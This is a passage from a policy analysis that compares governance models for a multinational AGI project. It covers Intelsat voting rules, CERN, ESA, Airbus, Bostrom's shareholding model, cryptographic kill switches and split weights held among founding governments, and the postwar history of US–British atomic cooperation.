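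Early Intelsat had a comparable monopoly. Hadshar and MacAskill note that a 1965 presidential memorandum prohibited the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States. Europe did not develop a successful launcher until 1979. The monopoly was fairly easy to enforce because a country could not build and launch a large rocket in secret. The new project would instead have to monitor data centers, many of which are also used for ordinary business.

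### A vote on releasing a model

With 52 percent of the equity, the United States would control routine decisions, which need only a simple majority of the votes. Under the main text of MacAskill's proposal, major decisions, such as deploying a new model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

If all the equity carried votes, a proposal would need 66.7 points to reach two-thirds. The United States and the other eight founders would have 67, just enough to pass it without outside votes. Any founder with more than a third of a point could therefore block a proposal unless countries outside the founding group supported it. The United States would need 14.7 of the 48 points that others hold, or 31 percent. Under the 1964 rules it needed 12.5 of 39, or 32 percent, so on paper the allies would have almost the same influence as they did then.

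But companies can't vote, so their purchases reduce the total number of votes and increase the American share of them. The 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership, which suggests that non-members would receive only money.

| Equity that carries votes | Total votes | US share | Other votes the US needs for two-thirds |
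|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0 percent | 14.7 |
| All except 11.5 points that companies buy | 88.5 | 58.8 percent | 7.0 |
| All except 23 points that companies buy | 77 | 67.5 percent | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6 percent | None |

The United States has two-thirds of the vote by itself once companies hold 22 of the 23 points if the reserved equity carries votes, or 12 if it doesn't. The project would also sell the 23 percent in stages, and unsold shares presumably wouldn't vote. The United States could therefore start with more than two-thirds, while the members are choosing a company to build the models and deciding what values to give them.

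The only restraint would then be that six founders must agree. The United States would still need five allies, and any four allies could stop it. This is a real limit, though the United States could pressure the allies one at a time.

The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this limit out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, regardless of how many founders agree. With the share sales described above, the United States alone could then choose the contractor, release a model's weights, declare that a country was no longer in good standing, and amend the treaty. MacAskill probably left out the second condition by mistake, since one of his main aims is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. Still, a government that signed the draft as written would have no veto.

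The 1964 treaty avoided this problem by requiring a margin above the largest member's quota. However large the American share became, the United States still needed votes from other members. MacAskill's treaty could do the same by requiring, for example, 15 points more than the largest member's votes, as well as the consent of six founders.

### When to renegotiate

MacAskill's terms would also be temporary. The members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could decide whether a system qualified as AGI.

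In the 1960s the allies could wait because they expected to catch up. With AGI, they might have much less to bargain with by the time talks began. A government whose AI systems could design better chips and weapons might no longer need Dutch equipment or British researchers. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance grows. The allies would do better to negotiate the most important permanent terms before AGI exists, even if that takes longer. Intelsat's temporary agreement was signed two years after the law that created COMSAT, and its permanent agreement entered into force four years after the first conference to negotiate it.

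### How AI differs from satellites

The benefits of AI could be far larger than those of communications satellites. Hadshar and MacAskill estimate today's satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market, even before AGI, at more than $600 billion. They argue that this makes agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a great deal. But the higher stakes also make it riskier for the United States to give up control. It could lose its majority at Intelsat without fearing that the other members would use the satellites to dominate it.

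Military value is a greater obstacle. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets, so Intelsat could concentrate on commercial service. The 1971 treaty excluded military purposes from the specialized services it could offer. Still, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programs. AI models are harder to divide this way, because the skills that help a company find flaws in its own software also help an army attack someone else's. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest giving full technical access only to a small group of trusted countries. They also hope AI could monitor how members use the models, though they call this far from certain.

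Allied governments have more to offer than they did in 1964, because American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. That leverage could win them better terms, but Hadshar and MacAskill expect it to slow negotiations, since the allies may hold out for longer.

Ownership may be the hardest difference to overcome. The US government had paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every American rocket. Congress created COMSAT before AT&T had built its network, so it did not have to buy out an existing business. Private companies now own the leading AI models and nearly all the chips. Before Washington could offer its allies a 48 percent stake, it would have to persuade or compel those companies to take part, and their shareholders would want something in return.

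## What CERN, the European Space Agency and Airbus teach about shared projects

Intelsat had one dominant member, but European governments have built large shared projects in which no country held a majority. CERN studies particle physics, the European Space Agency (ESA) develops satellites and rockets, and Airbus makes airliners. People who propose joint AI projects often borrow these names, but the three organizations have very different rules.

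| | CERN | ESA | Airbus before 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | States, if every member agrees | States, if every member agrees | Aircraft makers, with their governments' support |
| Who pays | All members, according to national income | All members pay for core work according to national income, and choose which other programs to fund | The partner companies, with large government loans |
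| Votes | One per state | One per state, but only participants vote on an optional program | Mostly by ownership share |
| Who gets the contracts | Usually the cheapest suitable bidder | Companies in each country, roughly in proportion to what it pays | The partners, by agreed national work shares |
| Who owns the results | CERN owns its machines, and anyone can use its findings | ESA, on behalf of the participating states | The partners |
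| Publication | All experimental and theoretical results | Scientific results, once the scientists responsible have used them | Little beyond what customers and regulators need |

### Equal votes and open results at CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the organization to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character." CERN can't do military work, and it must make its results generally available. Members pay according to their average national income over three years, but each has one vote. Budgets need a two-thirds majority. Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Spain pay about two-thirds of the budget but hold 5 of the 25 votes.

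The large members accept this because they have little to lose in a vote. A discovery like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used to threaten another country, and it is just as useful to German physicists if Portuguese physicists have it too. The members therefore mainly share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Because its research is open, CERN also rarely has to decide whom to trust. When it ended its cooperation with Russia in late 2024 over the war in Ukraine, the several hundred scientists affected had no secrets to take home.

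Forethought expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, which makes a scientific laboratory such as CERN a poor model for an AGI project. Investors pay for a training run because competitors can't freely copy the result. If a project published its weights, China would get them at the same time as the project's own members.

Equal votes would be an even greater obstacle. Suppose the nine founders in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" adopted CERN's rules. The United States has roughly 60 percent of their combined income, so it would pay about 60 percent of the costs, but it would have only one vote in nine. The other eight could approve or reject a training run over American objections, and Congress would be unlikely to fund a project on those terms. CERN also works slowly by the standards of AI. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated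 in 2008.

### Compulsory and optional programs at ESA

ESA grew out of two earlier organizations, one of which tried to build a rocket called Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, and no central manager had enough authority over all of them. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. France paid for most of its successor, Ariane, and managed the work. Ariane's first flight, in 1979, was a success.

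The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975) divides ESA's work into compulsory and optional programs. All members pay for the compulsory part, which includes science missions, but none has to pay more than 25 percent of the total. Rockets and many satellites are optional. Members have three months to opt out of an optional program, and those that do have no vote on matters that concern only that program. A country can volunteer to pay more than its normal share. Italy paid for 70 percent of the Vega rocket, and Italian companies won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*.

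Before an optional European Space Agency program enters a new phase, two-thirds of the participating states must agree, and those states must provide at least two-thirds of the money. Large contributors therefore have more power than their single votes suggest. Any participant, including a small one, can withdraw if costs rise more than 20 percent above the agreed budget.

An allied AI project could copy this structure by having every member pay for safety testing, while only some pay for a particular training run and receive the model. But a country that opted out of a training run could still suffer if someone misused the model, and it would have had no vote on whether to train it. Opting out of a space telescope doesn't carry this risk, because the country loses nothing if the telescope fails. The project would also have to drop the 25 percent limit on each member's share, because otherwise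 eight allies with less combined income than the United States would pay three-quarters of the bill.

### How geographical return works

ESA spends most of its money on contracts with industry, and its members want their own companies to get a fair part of the work. Under geographical return, a country's companies should receive contracts in proportion to what the country pays. ESA measures this with a return coefficient:

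return coefficient = country's share of contract value ÷ country's share of contributions

A member's return coefficient, its share of ESA contracts divided by its share of contributions, should ideally be 1. ESA's convention sets a minimum of 0.8, which members can raise but not lower. The agency gives more weight to technologically interesting work, so a contract for an engine counts for more than one for concrete.

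Suppose countries A, B and C pay 50, 30 and 20 percent of the budget. So far, companies in A have won contracts worth €500 million, companies in B €320 million, and companies in C €120 million, and all the contracts carry the same weight. One contract remains before the next review. A company in A bids €50 million for it, and a company in C bids €60 million.

| Country | Share of contributions | Coefficient if A's company wins | Coefficient if C's company wins |
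|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 percent | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| B | 30 percent | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| C | 20 percent | 0.61 | 0.90 |

If the cheaper bid wins, C falls well below the minimum. The other bid brings C to 0.90 but costs €10 million, or 20 percent, more.

The convention doesn't force ESA to choose the more expensive bid immediately. It calls for a formal review every three years, after which the director general has one year to correct any imbalance within the normal purchasing rules. If that fails, correcting the imbalance takes precedence over those rules. ESA plans ahead to avoid this, and its *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* warns bidders to watch for specific requirements, especially on subcontracting. A French company might therefore hire a Portuguese supplier it would not otherwise have chosen.

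CERN also tries to spread its contracts, but with less effect on prices. A company from a country that has received too little work can generally win by matching the lowest bid, if its original offer was close enough.

### What the return rule costs

It is hard to measure how much geographical return adds to ESA's costs, partly because companies that expect to lose because of their nationality may not bid. In his 2024 report on competitiveness to the European Commission, Mario Draghi blamed the rule for fragmented supply chains and duplicated factories, and recommended phasing it out. Defenders reply that governments would contribute less to ESA without it. The rule also did not prevent commercial success, since Europe won about 40 percent of the world market for heavy rockets and satellites while it was in force.

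Critics often cite Ariane 6, which companies in 13 countries help build. ESA's members approved it in December 2014 and planned a first flight in 2020, but it did not fly until July 2024. The last Ariane 5 had flown a year earlier, which left Europe without its own heavy rocket, and ESA had to buy launches from SpaceX. In 2023 governments agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year.

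But the delay is weak evidence against geographical return. ULA's Vulcan rocket took almost as long, though it had no national quotas to satisfy. New rockets are often late, and the pandemic slowed work on Ariane 6. The subsidy is stronger evidence, because it suggests Ariane 6 can't match SpaceX's prices. But SpaceX builds most of its rocket itself and reuses the most expensive part, so the return rule explains only some of the price difference.

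ESA has begun to loosen the rule. Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024) reports that contract winners will be able to choose how to spend the money, starting with launches. Eurospace, the European space industry's trade body, supports simpler purchasing in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, but calls the reform "a delicate balance" because countries with young space industries also need opportunities.

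An AI project would have less work to divide among its members than a rocket program. Members could share out data centers, chip purchases and safety research, but splitting the decisions in one training run among nine national teams would probably repeat the mistakes of the Europa rocket. Those decisions are the hardest part to divide, and a country learns how to build the next model by making them.

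### How long Airbus took to compete with Boeing

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 because their separate aircraft makers couldn't compete with American companies. Spain joined in 1971. Britain's government had pulled out of the plan in 1969, and Britain became a full partner only in 1979. The partners divided the work by country, with France responsible for final assembly, Germany for fuselages, Britain for wings and Spain for tails.

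Governments lent Airbus much of the money to develop each new model. Airbus repaid them through a charge on every plane it sold, so if a model sold badly, the governments absorbed much of the loss. Private lenders would have wanted far better terms for taking that risk.

Airbus took a long time to find buyers for its planes. The first, the A300, entered service in 1974, and Airbus then went more than a year without a new order. In 1977 it lent four planes to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines for six months, and Eastern later bought 23. The A320, which entered service in 1988, made Airbus a serious rival in the largest part of the market. In 2003, after 33 years in business, Airbus delivered more planes than Boeing for the first time.

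For most of that time, Airbus was a partnership without factories. The partners owned it and also sold it parts, so each had reason to charge high prices and hide its real costs from the others. In 2001 they combined the business into a single company with one management, but national divisions remained. In 2006 Airbus announced long delays to the A380, partly because German and French engineers had used different versions of their design software and the wiring didn't fit.

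The loans also caused a long trade dispute. A 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe limited government loans to a third of a plane's development costs. The United States withdrew from it in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), while Europe complained about American support for Boeing. The WTO found illegal subsidies on both sides. In 2019 it allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 it allowed Europe to impose them on about $4 billion of American goods. The two sides agreed to a five-year truce in 2021.

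Airbus is good evidence that patient governments can create a competitor to a dominant American company. But airliners stay in production for decades, so a late entrant can still sell a good one. AI models lose much of their value within months, and an allied project that took even ten years to catch up might not do so until after AGI arrives.

### What the "CERN for AI" plans copy

MAGIC, the multinational AGI consortium proposed in 2023, would have joint public funding and a central facility, like CERN. But its work would be highly secure, while CERN's is largely open. MAGIC would also ban advanced AI development elsewhere. CERN has no equivalent ban, and its convention requires it to cooperate with national laboratories. MAGIC is closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international authority to own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union rejected that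 plan. The MAGIC proposal doesn't address whether a ban is politically feasible or how members would enforce it.

The European Commission's version is much more modest. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, and the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in November 2025. RAISE links existing facilities instead of building one large laboratory, and its core is €107 million in research grants, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* also lists €600 million for researchers' time on future data centers and €75 million for training and recruiting scientists. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in late August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing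 soon* (2026).

RAISE shares CERN's commitment to public science, but it has no treaty, central laboratory or large machine. Its main purpose is to help scientists use AI, and it isn't trying to build AGI, so it resembles the Genesis Mission more than MAGIC. Like Genesis, it relies partly on companies, and Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have pledged support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*.

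CERN is now working with Mistral, the leading French AI company, on a model called Flare. They will train it on billions of simulated particle collisions to help physicists interpret experiments. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that they have announced no budget or timetable.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union's larger effort is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories," data centers for training and running advanced AI models. The Commission opened bidding on July 30, 2026. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the EU could give €500 million each to up to four smaller projects and €1 billion each to up to three larger ones, for a total of up to €5 billion. The participating countries would match that amount, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors.

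The full €30 billion would be about a twentieth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 alone. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion of it is committed, equal to the EU's maximum contribution to the first phase of all seven projects.

In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids on the larger projects from November 12 to December 3. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived, though three weeks remained and few companies submit such bids early. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Bids for the smaller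 projects are due in February 2027.

The gigafactories are structured more like ESA's optional programs than like CERN. Countries that want one help pay for it, and much of the benefit stays within their borders. Spain's government, for example, has joined a bid with Telefónica and Banco Santander. But a few bidders plan to work across borders. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a consortium that would connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

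The countries will share computing capacity but not an AI model. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and 18 member states will jointly buy time on the machines, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Companies and universities can use that time for their own projects. No one is responsible for combining the seven sites for one large training run. Most of the chips will be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. An American export control could therefore delay Europe's effort to depend less on the United States.

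### An "Airbus for AI" without the United States

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom build a competitor to American and Chinese AI companies. Each country would contribute a national laboratory or a company such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere. The joint Public AI Company would do the expensive pre-training and sell access under one brand. National members would then adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centers, much as national airlines fly planes that Airbus built.

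The proposal copies Airbus's mix of public money and commercial goals, along with its division of labor. It drops Airbus's fixed national work shares, so members' roles could change as their abilities did. The company would start with a few laboratories and existing open models, and would have a plan for closing down if it failed. These changes are sensible, but the first governments to lose work would probably ask for quotas.

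Tan and colleagues also think such a consortium would "immediately become a global contender," which seems unlikely given their own figures. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent even in France. Governments could make their own agencies buy from the new company, but they would have a harder time persuading everyone else to use a weaker model.

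The argument that the consortium would have enough talent is somewhat stronger. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) calculates that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who left for American companies years ago, so the consortium would have to persuade many of them to return. The paper also acknowledges that the consortium's members would need much more investment to keep up as the best models improve.

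Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Tom Reed he estimates it would cost allied democracies about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier models. That is $125 billion a year, which as a share of today's American economy is close to what the Manhattan Project took at its peak. It would buy several times what Europe has planned for its gigafactories. Allied governments could afford it together, but they have shown no sign of agreeing to spend that much.

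Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a cheaper course, in which these countries build enough capacity of their own to keep a choice of suppliers. It argues that they can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and shouldn't try to become self-sufficient. A choice of suppliers would protect a hospital or a tax office from losing its AI service overnight, but the most advanced models would remain under American and Chinese control.

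## Why the United States and its allies would join, and what would stop them defecting

The United States can already build advanced AI without its allies, who would need years and perhaps $500 billion to build a rival. A consortium therefore has to offer Washington something it lacks and convince the allies that Washington will keep its promises once the system works.

### What each side would gain

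In his treaty design for Forethought, MacAskill argues that the United States would gain foreign talent, a more secure supply of chips, greater legitimacy and partners to share the cost. Cost-sharing looks like the weakest of these benefits. He expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight smaller founders paid 15 percent of that, they would contribute $150 billion, about a fifth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

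Talent may matter more. Foreign researchers might become reluctant to help build AGI that would leave their own countries powerless. MacAskill thinks some of the best American researchers would also prefer an international project and accept its security rules more willingly. Nobody has tested this, but OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in court, which shows that some researchers care who controls their work.

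Membership could also give the project priority access to advanced chips and deny the best ones to countries outside the agreement. Washington has already obtained some of this without giving up any votes. It coordinated its 2022 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

The allies would join mainly because they would otherwise have no say. They experienced this in June 2026, when an American order cut off every customer's access to Fable. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act.

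Whether the United States would join depends heavily on what its leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity, they have little reason to share control. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might give up much more to secure allied help. MacAskill thinks the project is more likely to happen if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity.

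### How credible the allies' threats are

MacAskill also lists ways for allies to pressure Washington. The most obvious is to withhold chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines, and the German company Zeiss supplies their mirrors. But factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, so the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan to hurt the United States. The machines already there would keep working until they needed parts or repairs. Washington could also retaliate by withholding the machines' light sources, which ASML builds in San Diego.

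South Korea could do damage sooner, because its companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and the American company Micron could not quickly replace them. But South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and relies on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea, so its government would take an enormous risk by defecting.

Allies could threaten to supply China instead. Supplying China would anger Washington more than almost anything else, but it would also strengthen the country Japan and South Korea worry about most.

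If the allies closed their markets to American AI, American companies would lose revenue, but the allies' own hospitals and businesses would lose useful tools. The Netherlands and Germany would have trouble doing this alone, because the European Union sets their trade policy. They could more easily stop their public agencies from buying American models. A ban on citizens working for American projects would be weaker still, since democracies rarely stop people from emigrating and the United States could offer these workers residence.

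MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and war. Britain seems unlikely to attempt any of these, because the missiles that carry its nuclear warheads come from a stock it shares with the United States. The remaining threat is to build an allied "Airbus for AGI," which would take too long if AGI is close.

MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they feared losing all their power. He adds that the threats need not be very credible because the allies would ask for so little, and the United States would still control most decisions. This is reasonable, but allies that ask for little would also get little protection. They would do better to form a coalition before they approach Washington, as MacAskill proposes.

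### Data centers, shutdown keys and split weights

MacAskill designed his safeguards mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has AGI.

Half of the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States, in other founding countries. This needs no new technology, since companies already run data centers in many countries. But the draft treaty would allow all of that half to be in one country. Even spreading it evenly would give the other members limited protection against a US defection. If compute grows fivefold a year, losing half of it sets a project back only about five months, and the US government could use private data centers to make up the loss.

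The data centers would also have kill switches, which the leaders of every founding country could use. MacAskill doesn't say how many of them would have to agree. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more precise arrangement. Each country holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centers, which run only while enough messages arrive.

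With nine founders, the project could set the minimum at four messages. At least six governments would then have to stay silent to stop the machines. If the minimum were nine, any one government could halt the project, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel about trade. Because the machines stop when too few messages arrive, a host country couldn't keep them running by cutting the cables, as it could if the switch depended on a stop command.

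The signatures use ordinary technology that already protects software updates, but there is no public example of several governments sharing such a switch over a large AI data center. The host's engineers could try to replace the software that checks the messages. Building the check into the chips would make that harder, but the leading chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, are American companies, and the US government could press them to help bypass it.

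The last safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible." For a stored file, it is. The project could encrypt the weights with a single key and divide that key by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a threshold of six, a computer creates a curve with five random coefficients:

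f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The key is k, and each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so they reveal nothing about it.

To run a model, chips generally need its weights in readable form, so a working copy has to exist in a data center on some country's soil. Training exposes the weights even more, because they change constantly for weeks or months while engineers check the results. Some processors have protected areas that the operator can't normally read, but in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke this protection on Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A government that had occupied a data center would have the same access and a much larger budget. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are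 far too slow for the largest models.

A host state could also seize the buildings and chips. If the locks on the existing model held, the host would have to train a new one, but the contractor's engineers would know how, and many of them would probably be American. The locks might delay a takeover by weeks or months, which could leave time to negotiate unless AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage first.

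Allied governments could also seize equipment, which Bostrom counts as a last resort if the United States breaks the agreement. Spreading the data centers across countries gives each host equipment it could seize in retaliation. This should discourage betrayal, but it also gives more governments the opportunity to betray the others.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how the United States may treat a partner after a joint weapons project succeeds. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a small amount of uranium-235 could make a bomb. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort in October 1941, when British research was ahead, but British officials hesitated. By early 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British and sharply limited what they shared with them.

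Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. Britain let the president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the work.

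Britain sent dozens of scientists. About twenty went to Los Alamos, where Peierls led a group working on the plutonium bomb, and others helped to enrich uranium. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments agreed to end it.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act) in August 1946. It prohibited sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime promises to Britain. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to consent before the United States used the bomb.

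Bostrom cites this history as a reason to doubt agreements with Washington. A treaty approved by the Senate would be stronger than the secret promises of two leaders. But when a treaty and an act of Congress conflict, American courts apply whichever came later, so a future Congress could shut out the allied members of an AI project in the same way.

Britain recovered because its scientists took their knowledge home. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that tested a British bomb in October 1952. Congress loosened the law in 1958, after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States and Britain resumed close nuclear cooperation. The allies in an AI project might therefore protect themselves best by placing their own engineers in the most important jobs, so that they could rebuild the system at home. They would also need the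 compute to do it, and they might have less time than the six years Britain took.

### What allied governments are doing

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a US-led AI alliance in late 2026. The group coordinates the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other AI inputs. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among the areas where members should form partnerships, but it creates no joint model, budget or voting system.

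Pax Silica's first infrastructure project is an industrial zone in the Philippines, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, explained the group's purpose in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, saying the United States must make "American-led systems" the global default. That would make the allies suppliers and customers, with no share in control.

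On November 15, the United States and nine partners signed another declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits them to protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure and to setting up working groups. None of the five proposed groups would build a model. The signatories include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but not the Netherlands, Germany, Canada or New Zealand, the other four allies on MacAskill's list of founders.

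Britain wants common rules for AI developers. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

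The compact would have little effect without American support, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. More than 20 mostly European countries had just called for binding safety measures, which neither the United States nor China endorsed, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Germany and Canada supported the initiative, but Britain stayed out. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes the former minister Darren Jones, who said Britain wanted to stay close to Washington partly because of its special access to American models. If he is right, the United States can use that access to influence an ally's policy without making a threat.

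The newest joint project, the European Future AI Initiative, does not include the United States. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the nonprofit research laboratory on December 2 and are still setting up the public consortium that will own it. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

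The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, or 2 percent of the number Musk claims for Colossus 2. The laboratory plans to study simulation, new training methods and models of the physical world. It could make useful discoveries, but a laboratory this size won't give Europe much leverage over Washington.

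No government has publicly announced talks on a joint AGI project with the United States.

### Shares instead of votes

Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model, which needs no treaty. Private companies would build AGI under their host government's rules, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. There could be one leading company or several.

In one example, involving a single American company, one country's investors might own up to 20 percent. Some shares would carry one vote and others 10 or 1,000, and the company could reserve those with more votes for citizens of countries that accepted common AI rules. The American government would promise not to nationalize the company or tax away its profits.

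Bostrom's main argument for his plan is that it could happen. Private companies are already building AGI with investors' money, and they would resist a project that replaced them. The plan needs no huge public budget or new international organization. In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) estimates that it would take months to set up, compared with years for a treaty project, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

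He also trusts property law more than treaties, because foreign owners can sue in American courts for the compensation that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. Wealthy and powerful American shareholders would also have reasons to oppose a seizure.

Bostrom argues that investment would be fairer to the world than American nationalization. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's people, owned a project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stocks. This comparison somewhat understates the inequality under his plan, because founders and early investors hold a much larger share of the AI companies than of the stock market as a whole.

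Algon sorts the criticisms into three kinds. One is that the plan won't work, because China restricts foreign investment and even the United States may be unable to promise credibly that it won't nationalize. Bostrom replies that these obstacles make the plan less likely but not less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's financial promises. But a government can repay its debts and still take control of a company it considers vital to national security.

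Other critics object that the plan does too little about misuse, rogue AI or the need for a pause. Bostrom intends the plan for the period before superintelligence and thinks governments could add rules for most of these problems. He accepts that people who want a pause need a different proposal.

The third criticism is that the plan rewards the wrong people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to endorse another AI company. He objects to founders and early investors getting enormous wealth for work he believes made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom answers that society shouldn't confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules, and that blame is a better response. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates near 100 percent.

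For an allied government, the more practical problem is that shares don't guarantee access to the models. Foreign shareholders in Anthropic could not have kept Fable running in their own countries in June. The Fifth Amendment would not have helped much either, because the US government restricted the company's sales without taking its property. Bostrom acknowledges that Washington might limit exports of advanced AI, and that this might lead rival countries to keep building their own. He suggests starting with companies and adding treaties later, when governments are willing to sign them. For allies, the most useful treaty would guarantee access to the models and enough computing capacity on their own soil to run them.

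## Secrecy and protection against theft under each design

If the United States guaranteed its allies copies of its most advanced models, spies would have more places to try to steal them. Under each design, the project's leaders have to decide what to hide and from whom. "Secrecy" can mean keeping thieves from copying the model weights, rivals from learning the research methods, or the public from finding out what the systems can do.

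A project can keep some information secret while publishing or losing other information. Anthropic guards its weights and methods but publishes long accounts of what its models could help an attacker do. Meta has released the weights of many models but not the data it trained them on. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from nearly every American, but Soviet spies still stole the design.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

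Weights are one very large file, which a company can keep on a few closely watched servers, but methods are spread across code, chat messages, slides and researchers' heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists 44 ways to steal these methods. Some need no hacking, since an employee may say too much at a conference.

Stolen methods can be worth more than a stolen model, because a country can use the methods to train its own next model. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. At that rate, stealing two years' worth of new methods would help a country as much as having eight times as many chips.

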